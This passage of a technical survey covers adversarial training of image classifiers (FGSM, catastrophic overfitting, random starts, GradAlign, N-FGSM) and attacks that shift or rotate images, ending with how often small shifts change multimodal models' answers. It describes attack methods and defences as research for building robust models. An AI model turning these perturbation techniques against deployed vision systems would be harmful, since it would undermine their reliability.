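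Adversarial training differs from ordinary weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights directly. For logistic regression under FGSM, the weight norm is inside the logarithm in the earlier formula, ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)), so its effect fades once the margin m is large. An ℓ1 weight penalty keeps its full strength however confident the model is. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. With ℓ1 weight decay, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left a maxout network with an error rate above 5% on the training data.

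### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues used the half-and-half loss to train a maxout network on MNIST. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while the random-noise training described earlier hardly changed it. On unaltered digits, the error rate of the original architecture also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.78% over five runs.

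The network's average confidence was still 81.4% when FGSM fooled it. Adversarial examples made with the original network's gradient fooled the new network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with its own. This small gap may have been an early sign of gradient masking.

### Label leaking and masked gradients

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They trained the classifier Inception v3 on batches of 32 pictures, half of them perturbed by one step towards the class the network considered least likely. A network trained with a fixed budget ε became robust only to that budget, so they drew a different ε for each picture, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows accuracy with and without adversarial training.

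| Test pictures | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class, ε = 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class, ε = 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training nearly removed the effect of the one-step attack but gave no real protection against the iterative ones.

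When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested on FGSM examples, accuracy was much higher on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the perturbation contains information about that label. If the steps for cats and dogs tend to contain different patterns, a network can learn to recognise the patterns instead of the animals. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because the pattern was then harder to predict. They therefore recommend using the model's predicted label in one-step tests. The MNIST network from 2014 had leaked labels too, but nobody noticed because it leaked only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3.

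*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect without using true labels, and so disputes their role in it. In networks trained on one-step examples, the correlation between input gradients became slightly negative over a range of small budgets. A step along the original picture's gradient could then lower the loss and make the perturbed picture easier to classify, whether or not the step revealed a label.

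Tramèr and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2017. A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by curving its loss near the training pictures so that FGSM produces weak perturbations. The second solution masks the gradient, which would explain why the MNIST network in the previous section resisted examples made from its own gradient much better than examples made on a surrogate.

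### How the collapse happens

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described a sudden form of this failure and named it catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some robustness early in training, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within about one epoch (one pass through the training data), while its accuracy under FGSM rises.

A simple example shows why training can allow this. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, from 0 at the original picture to 1 at the FGSM example. The table compares a loss that is linear in t with one that is nonlinear.

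| Change in loss along the step | Slope at the start | Increase at the FGSM example | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2t | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| t − t² | 1 | 0 | 0.25, at t = ½ |

The bent loss is lower at the point FGSM training uses, although its maximum is higher. A penalty on the gradient would have risen fivefold. The two methods are not equivalent here because the remainder is as large as the linear term.

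During training, the collapse proceeds roughly as follows:

1. At first, the loss is nearly linear within the budget. FGSM finds perturbations almost as harmful as those from PGD, and training on them makes the network more robust.
2. Each weight update lowers the loss at the FGSM examples. Nothing in the training loss directly limits its value elsewhere within the budget.
3. The loss bends, and the gradient at the original picture stops being a good guide to the rest of the allowed set.
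4. FGSM examples become easy to classify, while PGD recomputes the gradient and finds the points where the loss is high.
5. The network now trains on examples that are hardly more difficult than the originals, so its updates no longer restore robustness.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this in a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also produced the collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer and a few filters, where a single filter could make the loss strongly non-linear near an input.

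Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the same kind of training more closely by saving the weights every few batches. Most of the robustness disappeared within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.

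That cosine started to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, so it gives a short warning. A weak test can miss the collapse. Accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. Images that the network classified by a narrow margin tended to lose their robustness first.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that training on a single step of DeepFool also causes the problem, so it isn't specific to FGSM.

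### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found that a random start could prevent the collapse. They draw a perturbation η uniformly from the allowed set, compute the gradient there, take a step of size α, and clip:

δ = Clip(η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)))

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts. All the runs used two standard ways of speeding up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and arithmetic done partly in 16 bits.

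| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
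| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but PGD training with the same speed-ups did 4.6 points better than the best FGSM run. The speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. In their measurements, the original PGD training took 4,966 minutes, while training with the speed-ups reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes with PGD and 6.3 minutes with FGSM.

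On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for "free" training. Robust accuracy was about the same at ε = 2/255 (43.4% for FGSM and 43.3% for "free" training) and slightly lower for FGSM at 4/255 (30.2% and 31.1%). The comparison did not include full PGD training.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by varying the perturbations the network sees, including changes smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after setting every pixel's change to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety can't be essential.

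They argue instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Each coordinate starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, moves by α, and stops if it reaches the limit. Averaging the squared result gives

mean squared change per pixel = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per coordinate is 0.79ε², so the root-mean-square change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The bound on the remainder, (β/2)‖δ‖₂², shrinks by about a fifth. With α = 2ε, every coordinate reaches the limit and the perturbation is back to its full length, which is consistent with the collapse at α = 16/255.

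FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step gave 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping.

A random start only raises the perturbation size at which FGSM training collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. With early stopping at ε = 16/255, FGSM with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD training.

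### Keeping the loss straight

A defender can penalise the bending of the loss instead of shortening the step. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, compares the gradient at the original picture with the gradient at a random point η within the budget. Local linearity regularisation searches for the perturbation with the largest remainder. CURE, the curvature penalty by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, compares the gradient at the original picture with the gradient a distance h away along z, the sign direction scaled to length 1. The last column applies each formula to the bent loss t − t², with t as the coordinate, and compares t = 0 with t = 1.

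| Method | Quantity added to the loss, times a weight | Straight loss | Bent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), averaged over η | 0 | 2 |
| Local linearity regularisation | max over δ of \|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L · δ\| | 0 | 1 |
| CURE | ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂² | 0 | 4 |

The cosine in GradAlign doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so GradAlign keeps FGSM accurate but relies on the FGSM examples to flatten the loss. CURE and local linearity regularisation were designed as alternatives to adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that neither method makes networks more robust than standard adversarial training, and that the search in local linearity regularisation takes about as much compute as PGD training.

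GradAlign was the only fast method in their comparison that avoided the collapse and remained robust at large budgets. It is slower than plain one-step training because it brings back the second differentiation of double backpropagation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report that it extends one-step training to ε = 16/255 but makes training three to four times slower. When they aligned the network's scores instead of its gradients, training took half as long and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment and found that the noise added to the picture prevented the collapse on its own.

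N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), likewise treats noise as a change to the training picture and not as part of the attack. The noise can exceed the budget, and the method doesn't clip the result:

x + η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)), with each coordinate of η between −k and k

If k = 2ε and α = ε, the typical change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 1.53ε. This is larger than a plain FGSM step, so shorter perturbations can't be the only reason that noise helps. Noise may help because the network has to classify correctly over a wider region, which makes it harder for a high loss close to the original picture to go undetected.

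Pan and Yao (2026) compared these remedies in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign had 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 5,612 seconds to train, while N-FGSM had 47.77% and took 1,941 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, N-FGSM was more accurate (18.79% against 17.87%), and GradAlign took longer than multi-step PGD training.

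ELLE, a newer method that encourages local linearity, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Those figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. ELLE averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, so PGD missed most of the failure.

### Competing explanations

The researchers agree that FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, but they disagree about why. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute it to the loss of local linearity. GradAlign supports their explanation, because it penalises this loss of linearity and prevents the collapse.

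*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls although the attack was meant to raise it. A few appear before the collapse, and AAER, a penalty that discourages them, can prevent the collapse. One would expect such examples once the loss begins to curve, so this explanation is compatible with the one based on linearity. AAER's benefit is less clear in Pan and Yao's tests, where a version combined with noise scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10, slightly below N-FGSM.

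*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a certain output whenever the input contains a trigger pattern. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger. Label leaking is a milder version of this and explains why accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures.

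*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that before the collapse, the network uses features that several classes share, and that afterwards it has lost them almost completely. The comparison covers only a few saved stages of training, so this loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

Pan kept a running average of past weights, which stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. After the collapse, moving in a straight line from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training neither prevents nor reverses the drift.

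This challenges the idea that a network collapses because collapsing lowers its training loss. Two details weaken the challenge. The training protocol used strong label smoothing, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong labels. With ten labels, the smoothed loss can't fall below about 1.44, so if Pan's measurement included smoothing, even a useful improvement would be a small percentage of the loss. Pan's argument about averaging also assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but he acknowledges that it does have one in plain FGSM training, where he measured it.

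### Does one-step training now match multi-step training?

At ε = 8/255, the best one-step methods roughly match PGD training on small networks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack from Pan and Yao's benchmark, along with results for Pan's later method. CIFAR-100 has images similar to CIFAR-10's, but with 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
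|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training. The one-step methods in the benchmark also average their weights, so the last row is the fair comparison. Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero only because the protocol keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out pictures. Pan co-developed the benchmark, LIET and the newest method, so independent tests would make the result more convincing.

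The benchmark doesn't cover larger perturbation budgets. GradAlign and noise augmentation made one-step training possible at 16/255, but the 2026 comparisons don't show whether it now matches PGD training at that size.

Reliability is also still a problem at 8/255. Without a safeguard, Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. The safeguard resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures drops more than 8 points below its best value. With it, none of the four runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. One run ended at 50.61% accuracy with the 8-point threshold. Raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, after the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

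## Moving the picture: the first-order expansion for image shifts

An attacker who can only shift a CIFAR-10 image controls two offsets instead of 3,072 pixel values. The first-order expansion also applies here if we write the shift as a perturbation.

### From a shift to a perturbation

Let x(u, v) be the brightness at column u and row v. After a shift of t pixels to the right, column u shows what used to be at column u − t. For small t,

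x(u − t, v) ≈ x(u, v) − t · ∂x/∂u

Write D₁ for the picture made of these horizontal derivatives and D₂ for its vertical counterpart. A shift of t₁ to the right and t₂ downwards is then roughly the perturbation δ = −t₁D₁ − t₂D₂, and the loss becomes

L(shifted x) ≈ L(x) − t₁(∇L · D₁) − t₂(∇L · D₂)

One backward pass gives ∇L, and the two inner products reduce it to the slopes of the loss along the two shift axes. The same rules for the best step apply, with two coordinates instead of thousands. If each offset is limited to size r, the attacker moves the picture by r along each axis, in the direction that raises the loss.

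Suppose a row of five pixels has brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the loss depends only on the middle three. We can estimate the horizontal derivative at a pixel as half the difference between its two neighbours.

| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Horizontal derivative | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Input gradient | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Product | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

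The products add up to −0.14, so a shift of t to the right should raise the loss by 0.14t. A half-pixel shift should therefore add 0.07 to the loss and change no pixel by more than 0.125. An FGSM step with ε = 0.125 would add 0.15. The shift raises the loss less because the attacker can't choose the sign of each pixel's change, and here the first pixel's contribution has the opposite sign to the other two.

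In a full picture, most such contributions may cancel, but a shift is a large perturbation, which partly offsets the cancellation. The half-black, half-white picture from the first section changed by 5.3 in ℓ2 norm when it moved one pixel. If the direction of a shift were unrelated to the gradient, its inner product with the gradient's direction would typically be 1/28 of its length for a picture of 784 pixels. To first order, that shift would have as large an effect as a step of length 0.19 along the gradient. But the first-order expansion is least reliable for perturbations this large.

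### Tangent Prop: training the slope to zero

Researchers used this derivative for training long before they used it for attacks. In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues aimed in *Tangent Prop* to train a network that reads handwritten digits to give the same output after a small shift or rotation. The shifted copies of a picture form a curved surface in the space of inputs, and the derivative pictures D₁ and D₂ span the plane that touches this surface at the original. Simard and colleagues call D₁ and D₂ tangent vectors. To compute a tangent vector, they transform the picture by a tiny amount, subtract the original and divide by the amount.

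If G(x) is the network's output and G′(x) the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input, then −G′(x)D₁ is the rate at which the output changes as the picture moves right. Tangent Prop adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

μ · (‖G′(x)D₁‖² + ‖G′(x)D₂‖²)

The constant μ sets the penalty's strength, and the minus sign doesn't matter because the products are squared. Computing each product takes one forward pass through a linearised copy of the network. If both products are zero, small diagonal shifts also leave the network's output unchanged to first order, because their tangent vectors are combinations of D₁ and D₂. The gradient penalties of the previous section shrink the input gradient in every direction, whereas Tangent Prop restricts it only in the few directions the designer chooses.

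The usual alternative was to add shifted copies to the training data. Simard and colleagues compared this approach with Tangent Prop on a small problem, learning a function of one variable that had to stay flat around three training points. Tangent Prop converged after 1,300 sweeps through the data, while training on extra points took 8,000, and Tangent Prop was about ten times faster overall. Their other experiment used 480 digits and tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. They report that the method reduces the amount of training data needed.

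If Tangent Prop succeeds completely, both of the attacker's slopes are zero at the training pictures. A shift of two or three pixels could still do harm, because the penalty limits the slope only at the unshifted picture. The detail in the picture determines how far it can shift before that slope becomes unreliable.

### A wave moved by one pixel

A picture of regular stripes makes the error easy to calculate. Let the brightness follow sin(2πu/λ), where the wavelength λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and write θ = 2πt/λ for the shift as an angle. At a point where the wave has phase φ, the true and linear pictures are

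- true: sin(φ − θ) = sin φ cos θ − cos φ sin θ
- linear: sin φ − θ cos φ

Averaging the squared difference over a whole wave and comparing it with the true change gives

relative error = √((1 − cos θ)² + (θ − sin θ)²) / (2 sin(θ/2))

with the absolute value of the sine if θ exceeds a full turn. For small shifts this is close to πt/λ, so the error depends on the shift as a fraction of the wavelength.

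| Wavelength | Shift of 0.5 pixels | Shift of 1 pixel | Shift of 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 8 pixels | 20% | 40% | 128% |
| 4 pixels | 40% | 81% | 410% |

An error above 100% means that the unshifted picture is closer to the true shifted picture than the linear approximation is. At wavelength 8 and a shift of 3 pixels, the linear approximation ranges from −2.56 to +2.56, while the real stripes stay between −1 and +1.

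All this error arises before the picture reaches the network, so even a linear classifier can be hard to attack by following the gradient. A curved loss adds its own error. When a striped picture shifts, a linear classifier's score rises and falls in a wave with the same wavelength as the stripes, if we ignore the borders. Real photographs contain many wavelengths, which give the loss peaks of different heights. As the shift goes from −24 to 24 pixels, detail with a wavelength of 8 pixels goes through six full cycles. Gradient steps from the original position climb the nearest peak, even if another is higher.

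Smoothing the picture first removes the detail that causes the largest errors. Simard and colleagues blurred their digits with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a pixel, which keeps 93% of the amplitude at a wavelength of 8 pixels, 73% at 4 and 29% at 2. An attacker can use the blurred picture only to choose a direction, since the target network will classify the sharp one.

### Interpolation, borders and downsampling

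Digital pictures have no values between pixels, so software must fill them in. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. In the five-pixel row, a shift of t to the right, with t between 0 and 1, changes each value xᵢ to (1 − t)xᵢ + t·xᵢ₋₁. If the loss is linear in the pixels, it rises by 0.18 per pixel of shift to the right and falls by 0.10 per pixel of shift to the left. The earlier estimate of 0.14 is the average of these two slopes. The slope jumps like this at every whole-pixel offset, so a local peak can form there even for a linear model.

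Interpolation also blurs the image. At an offset of half a pixel along one axis, each value is the mean of two neighbours, which leaves 92% of the amplitude at a wavelength of 8 pixels, 71% at 4 pixels and none at 2 pixels. A network may therefore fail on a half-pixel shift because of the blur rather than the movement. For a classifier with two labels and a linear score, however, the worst shift is always a whole-pixel one, because the score changes linearly along each axis between whole pixels. Trying all 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis therefore finds the worst one exactly, without a gradient.

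A 3-pixel shift pushes three columns out of a CIFAR-10 picture and leaves three empty columns, 9% of the area, on the other side. Software can fill them with black, with a mirror image of the nearby columns, or with the columns that were pushed out, which is called a cyclic shift. An attacker can also crop a window from a larger picture, which is closest to moving a camera. Each choice gives a different δ. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with black borders did much worse when tested with mirrored ones, and vice versa.

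Downsampling inside the network matters at least as much. Suppose one layer splits a row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair, and the next layer averages the results.

| Row | After keeping the larger of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0.33 |
| The same, moved right by 1 | 0 1 1 | 0.67 |
| The same, moved right by 2 | 0 0 1 | 0.33 |

A shift of one pixel doubles the average, and a shift of two restores it. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports this pattern in VGG-type networks, an older convolutional design, whose accuracy drops at a one-pixel shift and recovers when the shift is a multiple of the pooling size. A network that halves its resolution five times realigns completely only every 32 pixels. The slope at the starting position gives no information about these recoveries.

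The underlying effect is known in signal processing as aliasing. Sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its detail produces false patterns that change with the position of the samples. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that convolutional networks can give very different outputs when an image shifts by a single pixel, although engineers had often assumed that convolution made the networks insensitive to position.

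### Gradient search against a grid

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether an attacker can find harmful shifts and rotations by following the gradient. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The attacker therefore chooses three numbers: the horizontal offset, the vertical offset and the angle. The transformation was differentiable, so backpropagation could compute gradients with respect to all three.

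Their gradient search started from a random shift and rotation and took 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the allowed range. The grid search covered all 775 combinations of five horizontal offsets, five vertical offsets and 31 angles. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random shift and rotation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
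| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random try. Ten random tries lowered it far more, using only ten forward passes. The gradient search takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, and the full grid takes 775 forward passes, so a lack of compute doesn't explain why the gradient search did worse.

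To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual pictures against the horizontal offset and the angle. The surfaces had many low peaks. On MNIST they had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives no direction. Their earlier workshop paper, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, had suggested that the problem is hard for gradient search because it has so few dimensions. In that paper, gradient search reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 63.78%, while a finer grid of 4,900 combinations of shifts and rotations reduced it to 0.01%.

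A rough calculation supports the idea. A flat point, where all the slopes are zero, is a peak only if the loss curves down in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, one flat point in eight would be a peak with three parameters, and practically none would be with 3,072. A pixel attack can therefore nearly always keep increasing the loss. This also fits the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose PGD attacks on pixels reached similar losses from every starting point.

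*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) confirmed that the grid finds more errors than gradient search. Trying 7,500 combinations on some of the paper's networks lowered accuracy only slightly further.

Shifts alone did much less damage. The worst of 25 shifts left 89.80% accuracy on MNIST, 66.17% on CIFAR-10 and 60.42% on ImageNet, while rotations alone left 24.71% on CIFAR-10. The grid spacing affects how to read these figures. On ImageNet it was 12 pixels, so the grid skipped nearly all the possible shifts and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 pixels, so many of the shifted pictures were also blurred. Engstrom and colleagues didn't run gradient search on shifts alone, so their evidence against it concerns shifts and rotations together.

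The treatment of the border also strongly affects the results for shifts alone. In a further test, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with black before moving it, so that no content was lost, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. The combined attack still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10, so they concluded that cropping wasn't the cause of the drop. For shifts alone, however, accuracy with padding was higher on CIFAR-10 (83.38% instead of 66.17%) and lower on ImageNet (28.03% instead of 60.42%).

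Training against pixel perturbations gave no protection against image shifts. An MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ PGD examples had 34.13% accuracy under the worst shift, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary network.

Training on moved pictures helps more, especially when the defender selects difficult ones. On CIFAR-10, adding random shifts and rotations raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%, and training on the worst of ten random tries for each picture raised it to 69.17%. On ImageNet, random movements barely helped (32.90%), but the worst of ten gave 52.76%.

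Gradient search is more useful in training than in testing, because a training example only has to be harder than average, while a test that misses the worst movement overstates robustness. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty that keeps a picture's scores close to those of its moved copy. Grid accuracy was 77.80% when five gradient steps chose the copy and 75.9% when the copy was the worst of ten random tries.

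### More freedom: deformation fields

The gradient becomes more useful if every pixel can move separately. Let pixel i move by its own small offset τᵢ, with one horizontal and one vertical component. Write gᵢ for the input gradient at that pixel and dᵢ for the pair of spatial derivatives there. In a grey picture, the loss changes to first order by

−Σᵢ gᵢ (τᵢ · dᵢ)

If no offset may be longer than r, the gain is largest when each pixel moves a distance r along dᵢ, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of gᵢ. This gains r · Σᵢ |gᵢ|‖dᵢ‖, while moving the whole picture by r gains at most r · ‖Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ‖. In the five-pixel row, these sums are 0.26 and 0.14. The gap can be much wider in a large picture, because the pixels' contributions can cancel when they all move together but not when each moves in its own best direction. The sign step gains more than random noise for the same reason.

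A deformation of a 224 × 224 picture has 100,352 free numbers, far too many for a grid search. ADef, a 2018 attack, uses the gradient to choose a small deformation, applies it, and repeats the process until the label changes. Each step can be small enough for the linear approximation to be fairly accurate, but a long series of steps can still go wrong.

Without a further limit, the most effective deformation would move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions and scramble the picture. Xiao and colleagues' "spatially transformed adversarial examples" avoid this by using an optimiser to search for displacements that produce a wrong label while requiring them to vary smoothly across the picture. Engstrom and colleagues note that such attacks can fool networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations but require gradients from the target or a surrogate, while trying ten random shifts and rotations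 requires only the target's outputs.

ManiFool, by Kanbak and colleagues, also follows gradients but changes only a few parameters, such as a shift and an angle. Its robustness score is the length of the path it takes to a wrong label, measured along the curved surface of transformed pictures. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that this path is close to the shortest, because they found many local peaks. Fine-tuning on ManiFool's examples also appeared less effective than the training Engstrom and colleagues used, which takes the worst of ten tries.

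When an attack has between three and 100,000 parameters, a search can work without the gradient or a full grid. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) adds stretching and shearing, which brings the total to six parameters. A grid with only five values per parameter would take 15,625 forward passes. One of the searches the paper proposes starts from the best transformation so far and tries a random change. It increases the typical size of the changes by half after a success and reduces it by about 10% after a failure, so the size stays steady when one try in five succeeds.

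### Camera roll in a landing system

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested an attack outside classification, on a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera picture, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. An error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure. The attacker chose only one number, the camera's roll angle, which could be up to 30° either way.

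GeoRobust searches for the worst error without using a gradient. It divides the range of angles into intervals, tests a point in each and subdivides those that could still contain the worst error under at least one possible limit on how fast the error changes. On 100 pictures, GeoRobust caused the most failures, and Auto-PGD caused no more than random search. When the attacker could also change the contrast, Auto-PGD did worse than random search. With a roll of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, Auto-PGD's median error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per picture.

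Theau and Ducoffe blame local peaks in the error, as Engstrom and colleagues did for classifiers. The solver may also have contributed. The standard solver isn't differentiable, so they used a differentiable one for Auto-PGD. The two solvers had similar median errors, but on the network's imperfect corner estimates the differentiable one was sometimes far off, with a mean relative error of 58.6%. Gradients computed at such points may be of little use.

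GeoRobust discarded more than 80% of the range within ten iterations, but its guarantee of eventually finding the worst case assumes that the error never jumps. The study left out image shifts because a shift can make the system switch to a different detected object, which makes the error jump. A missed runway also causes a jump, because the study assigns it a fixed error of 5,000 metres.

### How sensitive are recent vision models to shifts?

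Modern image models, including many that don't rely on convolution, still react to small shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts, which bring new content in at the edge of the picture. They found that a one-pixel shift of this kind significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test pictures in models such as the widely used image encoders OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Networks designed to resist cyclic shifts could still be fooled 11% of the time by a realistic one-pixel shift.

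A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* measures the effect on XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, by trying 169 cyclic shifts of each ImageNet picture. The table compares the ordinary network with two modified versions. The "adaptive sampling" version uses the picture's content to choose which samples to keep when downsampling, and the "alias-free" version filters out detail that is too fine for the samples to represent.

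| XCiT-Small | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels | Worst half-pixel-grid shift, up to 3 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

For the ordinary network, the worst shift within 3 pixels did almost as much damage as the worst within 6. If the loss grew steadily with distance, the worst shift within 6 pixels should have done clearly more. The result fits better with a network whose output depends on how the picture lines up with its sampling grid. Removing this sensitivity took about seven times as much training time, mostly because of the filtering.

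Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They applied eight cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to each picture and counted the pictures for which at least one shift changed the answer.

| Model | Pictures with a changed answer | Share of all shifts that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
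| GPT-4o | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 4% |

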